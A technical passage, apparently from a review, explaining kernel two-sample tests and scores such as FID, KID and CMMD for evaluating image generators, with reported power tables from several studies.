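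Accuracy also varies with the judge. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that adults in their twenties correctly judged 88.5% of the July 2025 portraits, and those in their sixties 65.9%. The researchers tested 19 AI models that can interpret images on nearly all the same portraits. The best, gpt-5.6-sol, reached 92.8% in July 2026. Another, claude-fable-5, recognized all 132 generated portraits but labelled 23% of the real photographs as generated. People mistook real portraits for generated ones about as often as the reverse.

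*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) reports that three kinds of training each made participants better at spotting GAN faces. But generated content has also become harder to distinguish from real content since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

A weak judge's labels can give a powerful two-sample test when there are enough images. Suppose someone labels 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images and is right on 54% of them, the accuracy in Pavão's study. That makes 1,080 correct answers, compared with 1,000 expected from guessing, with a standard deviation of about 22. If the answers are independent, a test based on the number of correct answers has a power of about 0.97 at level 0.05. McCarty's MMD test had an estimated power of 0.27 on the same number of images, which a judge could match with an accuracy of about 51.2%.

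## Running the test on features from a trained network

A tester can bring some learned visual knowledge into the kernel test by passing every image through a trained vision network and comparing the resulting network features instead of the pixels. If h(x) is the list of features for image x, and k is a kernel on such lists, then

K(x, y) = k(h(x), h(y))

is a kernel on images, as Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) note in *Demystifying MMD GANs*. The MMD and the permutation test therefore work exactly as before, but two images now count as close when the network computes similar features from them.

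Inception-v3, the network behind the most common scores, learned to sort about a million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Moving a dog by one pixel does not change its class, so this training favours features that hardly change under such a shift. Two photographs of the same breed can have similar features even if almost none of their pixels match. But the features may omit details that do not help separate the classes.

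The permutation test keeps its level, because equal distributions of images give equal distributions of features, so a rejection still means that the image distributions differ. A failure to reject is weaker evidence that they match, because a characteristic kernel on features guarantees only that the test will detect a difference between the feature distributions, given enough images. If the network computes the same features from a good face and a faulty one, the test cannot detect the fault with any number of images.

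### FID, KID and CMMD

The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) dates from 2017 and is still the most popular score for image generators. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the 2,048 Inception features of the real images and another to those of the generated images, then computes a distance between the two:

FID = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2)).

Here m_r and m_g are the mean features of the real and generated images, Σ_r and Σ_g are the covariance matrices of those features, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

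Bińkowski and colleagues raise two objections to FID. First, Inception features are not Gaussian, because they are never negative and about 2% of them are exactly zero. Second, FID estimates are biased. A computed FID can never be negative, so it is positive on average even when the two distributions are equal. The FID between CIFAR-10's training and test images was still about 8.1 with 10,000 images from each set. The bias also depends on the generator. In one constructed example with 2,048 dimensions, FID reliably ranked two models in the wrong order even with 50,000 samples.

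Their alternative, the kernel inception distance (KID), is the unbiased estimate of MMD² on the same features with a cubic kernel:

k(x, y) = (xᵀy/d + 1)³,

where xᵀy is the inner product of two feature lists and d = 2,048. This kernel has no bandwidth to tune, and it compares the skewness of the features as well as their means and variances. Bińkowski and colleagues also wanted a score unlike the objectives that their own generators had been trained on. To limit the computation, they recommend averaging over small random subsets. *Octrees as an Explicit 3D Language* (2026) still follows this practice, with 100 subsets of at most 1,000 images, and applies the cubic kernel to features from a newer network, DINOv2, as well as to Inception features.

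CMMD changes both the network and the kernel. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), who proposed it in *Rethinking FID*, use CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and their captions to give matching images and texts similar features. They expected CLIP to represent varied scenes better than a network trained on 1,000 classes with one prominent object per picture. The kernel is Gaussian with a bandwidth of 10:

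CMMD = 1000 · MMD², with k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2 · 10²)).

"Rethinking FID" uses a Gaussian kernel because it is characteristic, so the score assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions. The estimate is also unbiased and needs fewer images than FID. For 30,000 images, it takes 0.07 seconds to compute, compared with 7 seconds for FID, not counting the time to run the network.

The bandwidth may undo much of a characteristic kernel's advantage. CLIP matches images with texts by the angle between their feature vectors, so users commonly scale each vector to length 1. Two such vectors are at most 2 apart, and a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 10 then varies only between 0.98 and 1. In this range the wide-bandwidth formula is almost exact, and CMMD is about ten times the squared distance between the average real and average generated vectors. Suppose the vectors have a total variance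 of 0.4, spread evenly over 50 directions. Generated images that varied in 50 entirely different directions would add only about 0.0003 to the score, while Jayasumana and colleagues report scores near 1 for real generators. A very wide kernel would also explain why they found that the bandwidth hardly affects the overall trends, because widening it further only rescales the scores.

### What the cubic kernel compares

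The cubic kernel can be split into exact parts. With u = xᵀy/d,

(1 + u)³ = 1 + 3u + 3u² + u³.

The square of xᵀy is the sum of (xᵢxⱼ)(yᵢyⱼ) over all pairs of features i and j, so it is the inner product of two tables of pairwise products. The cube is the inner product of two tables of triple products. Each power of u is therefore a kernel in its own right, and the constant cancels. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski use this to obtain

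MMD² = (3/d)‖Δm‖² + (3/d²)‖ΔM₂‖² + (1/d³)‖ΔM₃‖².

Δm is the difference between the average features of the two distributions. ΔM₂ is the difference between their tables of average pairwise products, and ΔM₃ is the same difference for triple products. If the means are equal, ΔM₂ is the difference between the covariance tables. This identity holds at every scale of the features, unlike the expansion of the Gaussian kernel.

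The formula uses only moments up to the third, so the cubic kernel is not characteristic. For example, a standard normal variable and a coin toss that gives 1 or −1 both have mean 0, average square 1 and average cube 0. The cubic kernel's MMD between them is therefore exactly zero, although the coin toss takes only two values.

Covariance differences contribute to the MMD, but with a small weight. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski caution that the coefficients alone do not determine the test's power, which also depends on the size of the moments and on chance variation. In their measurements on the Inception features of CIFAR-10, u averages 0.144 across pairs of images, with a standard deviation of 0.033. By a rough calculation, a change of 0.033 in u near this average changes the kernel by 0.130 through the linear part and by only 0.004 through the quadratic part. The cubic kernel is therefore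 close to a linear one on these features, and the MMD of a linear kernel measures only the distance between average features.

### Known changes in five feature spaces

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski measured which differences the usual kernels detect. They drew two separate samples of feature vectors from a collection of real data, altered the second in a known way, and ran a permutation test with 500 shuffles at level 0.05. They repeated this 20 times for each combination, and up to 50 times where the results were mixed. Most tests used 780 vectors in each sample, the size of the smallest musical genre in their data.

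Two of the five feature spaces contain Inception features of small photographs, one from CIFAR-10 and the other from STL-10. The third contains features that a network called CLaMP 2 computed from 23,636 folk tunes in written notation. The last two contain features that the networks VGGish and PANNs computed from 1,999 audio clips. The spaces have between 128 and 2,048 dimensions.

There were three main changes:

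- A mean shift moves every vector by the same amount in one random direction. The amount is a tenth of the radius, which is the square root of the total variance.
- A contraction moves every vector 10% closer to the average.
- A rotation turns the whole cloud of vectors slightly about its average. The mean and total variance stay the same, but the correlations between features change.

To make the changes comparable, the researchers measured each one by its transport distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance the vectors must move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is the same for the shift and the contraction, and at least as large for the rotation. The table gives the number of rejections in 20 runs.

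| Change | Kernel | Music and audio (three spaces) | Inception, CIFAR-10 | Inception, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | Gaussian, median bandwidth | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mean shift | Cubic | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Contraction | Gaussian, median bandwidth | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Contraction | Cubic | 0 to 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rotation | Gaussian, median bandwidth | 1 to 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Rotation | Cubic | 0 to 2 | 3 | 2 |

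The power formula for differences in means predicts the results in the first two rows. With 780 vectors, a shift of a tenth of the radius gives an n‖δ‖² of 7.8 times the total variance. A power of 0.9 requires only 2.6 times the total variance if the effective number of directions is 10, and less if that number is larger.

The formula for a wide Gaussian kernel also explains the gap between contraction and rotation. A 10% contraction lowers the total variance by 19%, while the rotation leaves the total variance unchanged and makes only small changes across the whole table of covariances.

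The same pattern appears in the scores people report. On Inception features of CIFAR-10, the mean shift moved KID by 24.8 standard deviations of its chance variation, the contraction by 1.1 and the rotation by 0.8. Someone using KID at this sample size would notice the mean shift but miss the contraction and the rotation. A score with the median-bandwidth Gaussian kernel moved by 28.8, 20.3 and 0.6 standard deviations for the same three changes.

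Radzikowski and Modrzejewski also imitated a generator with too little variety. They grouped the vectors into ten clusters and moved each vector towards the centre of its own cluster, which preserves the overall mean. The Gaussian kernel detected this in at least 19 of 20 runs in every space, and the cubic kernel in at most 2 of 20 at the weaker strength.

A missing kind of image is harder to detect. Removing half of the largest cluster moved the mean, and both kernels detected the loss through that movement. Removing half of the cluster whose loss moved the mean least led to at most 7 rejections in 50 runs for every kernel in all five spaces. People also have trouble noticing what a generator leaves out, so a tester may miss the fault both when looking through samples and when computing KID.

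### More samples or another kernel

Most image collections contain far more than 780 images. The researchers repeated the rotation on Inception features of CIFAR-10 with up to 20,000 images in each sample, using fewer runs at the largest sizes.

| Kernel | 780 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, median bandwidth | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
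| Gaussian, 0.22 × median | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Cubic | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 5 |

With the median bandwidth, the test needs between 5,000 and 10,000 images for near-certain detection, which takes about 90 seconds on an ordinary processor. With the narrower bandwidth, it needs 2,500 or fewer. In a separate set of 50 runs with 780 images, the narrower bandwidth gave 26 rejections. The results do not show that the cubic kernel would reach high power even with more than 20,000 images.

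At 780 images, the Laplace kernel on summed absolute differences was the only single kernel that detected the rotation in every run, far ahead of its Euclidean version. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski also varied the kernel's smoothness and tails, but neither closed the gap, so they attribute the result to how the kernel measures distance. The advantage disappeared when they replaced the features with their principal components, the main directions of variation, before running the test. With 64 components, the Laplace kernel detected the rotation in only 2 of 20 runs.

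The non-negative values of Inception features may explain this. Many features are at or near zero, and a rotation mixes them with others and pushes some below zero. This changes the distributions of individual features, which the leading term of the Laplace kernel's MMD² measures. Principal components are already mixtures and have no lower limit at zero. If this explanation is right, the kernel's success may not carry over to real generators, because generated images pass through the same network as photographs and their features are never negative either.

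### Tests on real generators

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski use the constructed changes to probe sensitivity and do not present them as models of what generators get wrong. They also ran ten comparisons that involved real generators, in twelve combinations with feature networks, again with 780 samples on each side. They tried the two default kernels, the narrower Gaussian, and a test that combines many kernels. Every configuration rejected in all 20 runs of every comparison, except that the narrow Gaussian never detected the difference between piano pieces and a model's continuations of them. Both sides of that comparison shared the first quarter.

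The only image generator among them was a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, which turns noise into an image over many steps. The difference between its output and real photographs moved KID by 71 standard deviations, about 90 times as much as the rotation did. At this sample size, the cubic kernel can tell this generator's images from photographs, but its weakness matters when comparing two good generators or diagnosing what is wrong with one.

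Results on CelebA suggest that using features would also have changed the outcome of McCarty's face test, which had an estimated power of 0.27 on pixels. Bińkowski and colleagues trained an MMD GAN on CelebA, and many of its faces were visually pleasing. They computed KID on random subsets of 1,000 faces, the sample size that McCarty used. The mean KID was 0.013, with a standard deviation of 0.001, compared with 0.000 for held-out photographs. A gap of 13 standard deviations would make a rejection almost certain. McCarty's generator was visibly flawed, and training it on the pixel MMD did not make its images particularly hard to distinguish from photographs using Inception features.

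### Noise that scores better than photographs

A generator trained on the features would have such protection. Chen (2026) took this to an extreme in *What FID Hides*, starting with 512 random-noise images of 64 × 64 pixels and adjusting their pixels directly until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 other real photographs measured against the same reference. When Chen repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, the noise scored 31.1 and real images scored 76.0.

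The noise gets a lower FID than real photographs partly because the sets are small. With only 512 images, chance differences between two sets of photographs produce a large FID even though the true distance is zero. Chen optimized the noise against the same photographs later used to score it, so it could match their mean and covariance, including sampling errors, in a way that held-out photographs cannot.

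A second experiment removes this advantage. Chen constructed an artificial distribution of features with two separate peaks and the same mean and covariance as the features of CIFAR-10, and drew fresh samples from it. With 2,000 samples on each side, its FID was 24.5, against 24.3 for real features. With 25,000, the values were 2.00 and 1.99. More data therefore does not help FID to tell the two distributions apart. (These were only lists of numbers, with no images behind them.)

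KID did no better than FID on the noise images. It was −0.00005 for the noise and 0.00001 for the held-out photographs, both negligible beside the 0.013 for GAN faces. Chen had not optimized the images for KID, but matching the mean and covariance removes the first two terms of the cubic kernel's identity, and the third is evidently small here. Other statistics on the same features, which Chen combined into a new test, did separate the noise from the photographs, so the features still contained evidence of the difference that FID and KID missed.

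Chen also measured the power of permutation tests based on FID and KID, using 200 CIFAR-10 images in each sample and 128 principal components of the Inception features. When the altered features varied 5% less than the real ones, the power was 0.08 for FID and 0.06 for KID, hardly above the significance level. When two of the ten image classes were missing, the power was 0.93 for FID and 0.88 for KID. This agrees with the results of Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, because dropping whole classes tends to move the mean. FID can even improve when the features lose variety. In 100 comparisons between a mild contraction and a severe one, FID gave the severe one the worse score only 27 times. KID did so 64 times, and random guessing would average 50.

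A score can also mislead without a deliberate attack if the generator uses the same features as the score. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) evaluates a generator whose images come from a space built on DINOv2 features, and describes CMMD as the more independent measure for that generator. On one set of captions, the paper's method had the best Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features for this generator, but its CMMD was 0.602, worse than the 0.559 and 0.579 of two alternatives.

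### Agreement with human raters

The case against Inception features rests largely on two studies of older generators. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected 207,000 answers from more than 1,000 people, who judged whether single images were real or generated. They tested 41 generators trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, faces or bedrooms, and measured each generator's realism by the share of images that people misjudged.

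Outside CIFAR-10, no common score computed on Inception features correlated strongly with this measure. People usually found the images from diffusion models the most realistic, but FID often ranked GANs above them. The researchers found that a lack of variety in the diffusion models' images did not explain the discrepancy. They then mapped which parts of an image most influenced the score. For faces, the most influential parts with Inception features were typically outside the face. CLIP features depended mostly on a few main elements, such as the lips and eyes, and DINOv2 features on the whole picture. Scores computed on DINOv2 features agreed with the human judgements.

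Changing the distance mattered much less. On any given network's features, the Fréchet distance and the cubic-kernel MMD ranked the generators almost identically. This is compatible with the large differences in sensitivity that Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found, because the samples in their real comparisons differed so much that every kernel detected nearly all of the differences. Different distances can easily produce the same ranking when the gaps are that large.

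There was less evidence that CMMD agrees with people. Jayasumana and colleagues compared a text-to-image model with a version of the same model that stopped before its last refinement steps. For each of 1,633 prompts, three raters chose the better of two images.

| Measure | Full model | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts won with raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
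| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |

FID and KID gave better scores to the version that the raters rejected. The researchers also damaged the full model's images by replacing a fifth of the codes from which a decoder builds the picture. FID again improved, to 18.02, while CMMD worsened to 1.190. But one pair of models is too few to establish how often CMMD agrees with people. Much larger collections of ratings are now available, and *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) uses three of them, the largest with 1.17 million human comparisons.

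*Gram-MMD* reports a limit to how well CMMD tracks realism. It uses 480 generated images, each rated for realism from 0 to 100 by at least 23 people. The images were sorted into 24 groups of 20, and each group was compared with 1,000 photographs. CMMD ordered the groups reasonably well up to a rating of about 60, but above that it no longer separated more realistic groups from less realistic ones. The paper's own score, an MMD on correlations between features from a network's middle layers, remained significantly correlated with the ratings over the whole range. The groups were small, and their images also differed in content, which affects CMMD, but a score that stops working near photographic quality is least useful for the best generators.

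The same paper reports that CMMD placed computer-rendered street scenes closer to real street photographs (0.494) than it placed real photographs of cars (0.517), and counts this as an error. It is an error if CMMD is meant to measure realism, but it is reasonable for a distance between distributions, because the renderings imitate the same streets and the car photographs show something else.

Doubts about FID have continued. *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025) reports a study in which 30 people chose the more realistic of two collages, one from the paper's own fast generator and one from an established diffusion model. The participants found it hard to see a difference, although the FID scores differed. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) still treats FID as a useful baseline, but describes it as misleading for faces because it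 depends on how closely the mix of ImageNet classes in the generated images matches that in the real ones.

Newer features still depend on their training data. *M3-Score* (2026), which evaluates generated X-rays and other medical scans, points out that CLIP was also trained on natural images. The ranking of generators can also depend on the kernel, even when the features stay the same. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski compared two music generators with real recordings 20 times, using VGGish features. Stable Audio was closer to the recordings in 19 of the 20 comparisons with the median bandwidth, but MusicGen was closer in all 20 with the narrower one.

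## Kernels learned from the data or combined

Most of the tests so far used a kernel fixed in advance, often with the median distance as its bandwidth. A tester can instead use some of the images to choose the kernel, or combine many kernels in one test.

### Training and testing on separate images

Sutherland and colleagues used the following procedure to choose bandwidths and pixel weights, and Liu and colleagues extended it to kernels built from neural networks:

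1. Split the real images at random into a training set and a test set, and do the same with the generated images.
2. Choose a family of kernels with adjustable parameters, such as a bandwidth or the weights of a network.
3. On the training images, adjust the parameters to make the estimate of J = MMD²/s as large as possible, where s/√n is the standard deviation of the MMD² estimate.
4. Fix the kernel and run an ordinary permutation test on the test images.

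The ratio J determines the test's power in large samples. In step 3, the program draws a batch of training images, estimates J, and changes the parameters slightly to increase it. Liu and colleagues add a constant, 10⁻⁸, to the estimated variance to keep the ratio from growing without bound when a kernel has almost no variation.

Maximizing the MMD alone works less well than maximizing the ratio of MMD² to its standard deviation. Multiplying a kernel by 100 multiplies MMD² by 100 but leaves the p-value unchanged. Even among kernels on the same scale, the one with the largest MMD can give a weak test. An MMD² of 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.0005 is much easier to detect than an MMD² of 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.010. On the Blobs data, Sutherland and colleagues found that maximizing the estimated MMD often selected a bandwidth with low power, where the estimate varied widely,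 while maximizing the ratio never did.

The MMD GAN also trains its kernel by maximizing the MMD alone, but uses it to train a generator. Liu and colleagues point out that a generator far from its target needs a weak kernel that indicates how to improve. The ideal kernel for a test separates the two distributions perfectly, but it would probably give the generator no useful direction.

The permutation test in step 4 should use images that were not used to train the kernel. Its level depends on the kernel being chosen without regard to which image belongs to which set, but step 3 trains the kernel to separate the two sets, including any chance differences between them. The kernel is not retrained on the shuffled sets. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that a test on the same data rejects a true null hypothesis far too often. For example, keeping the lowest p-value from 20 kernels with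 independent results gives a 64% chance of a false rejection at level 0.05. Training a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters searches over far more than 20 kernels. Retraining the kernel after every shuffle would restore the level, but 1,000 shuffles would require 1,000 training runs.

With separate test images, the level holds however badly the training went. A poor kernel costs only power.

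### From pixel weights to deep kernels

The kernel that detected the GAN's digits in every run gives each pixel its own weight:

k(x, y) = exp(−Σᵢ wᵢ²(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / (2σ²)).

Sutherland and colleagues trained the kernel's 784 weights and its bandwidth on 2,000 samples, in batches of 500. Each weight applies to a fixed position in the image, so this kernel is poorly suited to detecting faults whose position varies from image to image, such as misshapen hands.

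Liu and colleagues use a network to compare images more flexibly. Their deep kernel is

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y).

Here φ is a network that turns an image into a list of features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those lists, q is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network, ε and the bandwidths of both kernels together. The similarity of two images is q(x, y) if their features are the same, and falls to ε q(x, y) if their features are completely different.

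The factor q keeps images that are very far apart in pixel space from counting as similar. When ε is positive, q also makes the kernel characteristic, whatever the network computes.

Liu and colleagues prove that the kernel with the largest estimated ratio approaches the best kernel in the family as the training set grows, provided that there is a single best kernel and its s is not too close to zero. The theorem assumes that training finds the maximum, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network.

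They used the method to compare MNIST digits with the output of DCGAN, an early GAN built from convolutional layers. They trained each test on one subset of the data, ran it on 100 other subsets, and repeated the whole process ten times. The table gives the average power at level 0.05. The mean-embedding test compares the two sets through the witness function's values at a few trained points, and the frequency test makes a similar comparison at a few trained frequencies. Both classifier tests train a network to tell real images from generated ones.

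| Images per set | Gaussian, trained bandwidth | Deep kernel | Mean embedding | Frequencies | Classifier accuracy | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.188 | 0.555 | 0.414 | 0.107 | 0.193 | 0.234 |
| 400 | 0.363 | 0.996 | 0.921 | 0.152 | 0.646 | 0.706 |
| 600 | 0.619 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.294 | 1.000 | 0.977 |
| 800 | 0.797 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.317 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.894 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.346 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

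The deep kernel had more power with 400 images than the Gaussian kernel with 1,000, even though the Gaussian's bandwidth was also trained. Liu and colleagues suggest that the mean-embedding test did well because a trained point can mark a kind of digit that appears only in the real images or only in the generated ones.

Liu and colleagues' other image experiment compared two collections of real photographs, the CIFAR-10 test set and CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 images that other researchers collected to imitate it. Image classifiers are less accurate on CIFAR-10.1, but its creators' classifier-based test had not rejected the hypothesis that the two sets come from the same distribution. Liu and colleagues trained on 1,000 images from each collection and tested on 1,031. The deep kernel rejected the hypothesis in 74.4% of tests, the mean-embedding test in 58.8%, the classifier score in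 52.9%, classifier accuracy in 45.2%, the Gaussian kernel in 31.6% and the frequency test in 17.1%.

Each run used all of CIFAR-10.1, so its 100 tests shared the same 1,031 new photographs. The rates therefore apply to this collection and are not quite estimates of power on fresh samples. A rejection here is also not evidence of a difference in realism, because every image is a photograph.

### Classifiers as kernel tests

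A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier on half of the images and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are equal, no classifier can do better than chance on new images. Liu and colleagues prove that this is an MMD test with an unusual kernel. Let f be the classifier's score, with f(x) > 0 meaning "real", and define

k(x, y) = 1/4 if f(x) > 0 and f(y) > 0, and 0 otherwise.

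This kernel has a single feature, which is 1/2 for images that the classifier labels as real and 0 for the others. The average feature is half the share of images labelled real, so

MMD = ½ |Pr(f(x) > 0) − Pr(f(y) > 0)|.

The accuracy, with equal numbers of real and generated images, is

½ Pr(f(x) > 0) + ½ [1 − Pr(f(y) > 0)] = ½ + ½ [Pr(f(x) > 0) − Pr(f(y) > 0)].

The MMD is therefore exactly |accuracy − ½|, so an accuracy of 54% corresponds to an MMD of 0.04. A person who labels images as real or generated also defines such a kernel, so the classifier need not be a network.

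Accuracy gives a confident answer and a near guess the same weight, which adds chance variation. The classifier-score test instead compares the average classifier score f in the two sets, and it is the MMD test with kernel f(x)f(y). Both tests use only one learned function. A deep kernel uses many learned features, and the permutation test then computes a new witness function on those features from the test images.

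Liu and colleagues tested different combinations of kernel and training objective with the same type of network to separate the effects of the two. These are the results on MNIST with 400 images per set.

| Kernel | Trained as a classifier | Trained to maximize MMD | Trained to maximize J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label | 0.646 | – | – |
| Classifier's score | 0.706 | 0.845 | 0.935 |
| Gaussian on features | 0.784 | 0.680 | 0.976 |
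| Deep kernel | 0.803 | 0.760 | 0.996 |

Training on J was best for every kernel. The simple score kernel trained on J had more power than the deep kernel trained on either of the other objectives, so the objective mattered at least as much as the kernel.

### Combining kernels without splitting

A tester with few photographs may prefer to use all of them in the test. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) uses all the images to choose a kernel from a fixed list, then corrects for having made that choice. It compares this method with a naive one that makes the same choice but uses a chance distribution valid only for split data. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) points out that this kind of correction works only for linear-time estimates of the MMD, which need far more images than the full estimate.

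MMDAgg, by Schrab and colleagues, runs an MMD test with every kernel in a collection and rejects if any of these tests does. Each test has to be stricter to keep the overall level at 0.05. Dividing the level by the number of kernels is always enough, so with ten kernels each test could have a level of 0.005. But tests with neighbouring bandwidths tend to reject together, which makes this division stricter than necessary. If all ten tests always gave the same result, each could use the full 0.05.

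MMDAgg sets each kernel's rejection threshold from the data. It uses one set of reshuffled samples to estimate how large each kernel's statistic gets by chance, and another to estimate how often at least one kernel would reject by chance. A numerical search then finds the loosest thresholds that keep this rate within 0.05.

MMD-FUSE, by Biggs and colleagues, combines the estimates into a single number before testing. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) gives its basic form as

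FUSE = (1/λ) log( average over kernels of exp(λ · MMD²) ).

This expression is close to the average of the MMD² estimates when λ is small and close to the largest estimate when λ is large. An ordinary permutation test recomputes the whole expression for every shuffle, so it keeps its false positive rate at the chosen level without further correction.

Taking the largest estimate would also keep the false positive rate at the chosen level, but the same paper explains that the largest estimate grows with every added kernel, relevant or not, and that the scale of the MMD depends on the bandwidth. A noisy kernel could then dominate the shuffled results and hide a real difference at another bandwidth. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) adapts the method to a related statistic and first divides each estimate by the typical size of that kernel's values, which makes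 the kernels more comparable.

The computation for either test grows with the number of kernels, the number of shuffles and the square of the number of images. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) uses 1,999 shuffles for MMD-FUSE. For MMDAgg, it uses two sets of 1,999 resamples, plus 50 search steps. When there are equal numbers of real and generated images, MMDAgg can save time by pairing each real image with a generated one and randomly swapping them within each pair, instead of shuffling all the images.

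Combining kernels also helps on network features. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that MMDAgg detected their rotation in every run with 2,500 or more images per side, while a test with the median bandwidth needed 10,000. *DUAL* (2025) combines kernels after training them, using a set chosen to differ from one another. It reports more power than the deep kernel, MMDAgg or MMD-FUSE on DCGAN digits and on two versions of ImageNet.

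### Rescaling directions in feature space

Santoro and Panaretos (2025), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding*, keep a standard kernel but compare more of its features' statistics. The MMD uses only the average feature vectors μ(P) and μ(Q). Their test also uses S(P) and S(Q), the tables of average products between features. It treats each distribution as a Gaussian in feature space and measures how much the two Gaussians differ:

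D = ½ ‖(S(Q) + γI)^(−1/2) (μ(P) − μ(Q))‖² + ½ Σᵢ [hᵢ − log(1 + hᵢ)].

I is the identity matrix, γ is a small positive number, and the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of (S(Q) + γI)^(−1/2) (S(P) − S(Q)) (S(Q) + γI)^(−1/2).

The squared norm measures the shift in each direction relative to the typical size of the features in that direction, much as Hotelling's test does with standard deviations. Adding γ keeps the calculation possible even when there are more directions than images. The sum over i adds a positive amount for every direction in which the average products differ.

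As γ shrinks to zero, D tends to zero if P = Q and to infinity if they differ. This holds for the exact distributions, but two finite samples are practically never identical, so a very small γ also magnifies their chance differences. Santoro and Panaretos therefore try seven values of γ with each of six bandwidths, and divide the significance level by 42 to correct for the number of combinations.

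The correction requires a p-value of at most 0.0012, but the image experiments used only 200 shuffles, which cannot give a valid p-value below 1/201, or about 0.005. The level is therefore not strictly guaranteed in these experiments, although the measured rate of false rejections was at most 7%.

The next table gives the share of 75 runs in which each test rejected. The regularized MMD is an earlier test that also rescales the directions but compares only the average features.

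| Comparison | Images per set | Gaussian embedding | Regularized MMD | MMDAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and DCGAN | 100 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| MNIST and DCGAN | 200 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| MNIST and DCGAN | 300 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 250 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 500 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 750 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
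| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

The regularized MMD came close to the new test, so rescaling the directions probably accounts for most of the advantage over MMDAgg. Neither test needs a trained network. With 200 digits per set, the Gaussian embedding test rejected in 82% of runs, compared with 56% for Liu and colleagues' deep kernel, which was trained on additional images. The two studies may have used different DCGAN samples, but the comparison suggests that a fixed kernel on pixels can compete with a learned one if the test makes better use of the kernel's features.

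The main drawback is computing time. Each shuffle requires matrix calculations whose running time grows with the cube of the total number of images, rather than the square. Santoro and Panaretos mention a shortcut that estimates S(P) and S(Q) from a small subset of the images.

### A test on blended images

*Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) trains a network on blends of real and generated images. Suppose we average a random real image x and a random generated image y, pixel by pixel. If both come from the same distribution, we can't tell from the blend which image contributed what, so the average of y − x over all pairs with the same blend is zero. But if some generated images and no real ones have a bright spot in one corner, a faint spot there in the blend must come from y, so the average of y − x is positive at that spot.

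The test trains a network h on half of the images to predict y − x from an equal blend of x and y. It then scores each held-out pair by the inner product of the prediction and the actual y − x. When P = Q, swapping x and y leaves the blend unchanged and reverses the sign of the score, so positive and negative scores are equally likely whatever the network has learned. Randomly flipping the signs of the scores therefore shows how large their average gets by chance. Equal blends can miss certain differences, so the full method also uses unequal ones, and treats each blend symmetrically with its mirror image, in which the proportions of x and y are swapped.

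One version trains the network to minimize its squared prediction error. The other maximizes the average score divided by its standard deviation, a ratio like J.

Wang and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1 and with the output of four generators: ScoreSDE, a diffusion model; rectified flow, which turns noise into images by following a learned flow; MeanFlow, which generates an image in one step; and StyleGAN-XL, a GAN. The next table shows the power of each test in percent at level 0.05. For the generators, each test had 1,000 images per set. Tests that split the data used 500 for training and 500 for testing, while MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE used all 1,000. The comparison with CIFAR-10.1 used about twice as many images. AutoML is a classifier test that selects and trains its model automatically.

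| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | ScoreSDE | Rectified flow | MeanFlow | StyleGAN-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-flow, trained on ratio | 99.5 | 32.3 | 40.3 | 59.6 | 36.3 |
| Zero-flow, trained on error | 99.8 | 10.0 | 16.6 | 35.0 | 23.2 |
| MMD-FUSE | 94.0 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 79.0 | 18.0 |
| MMDAgg | 86.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 75.0 | 22.0 |
| Deep kernel | 83.3 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 28.1 | 14.7 |
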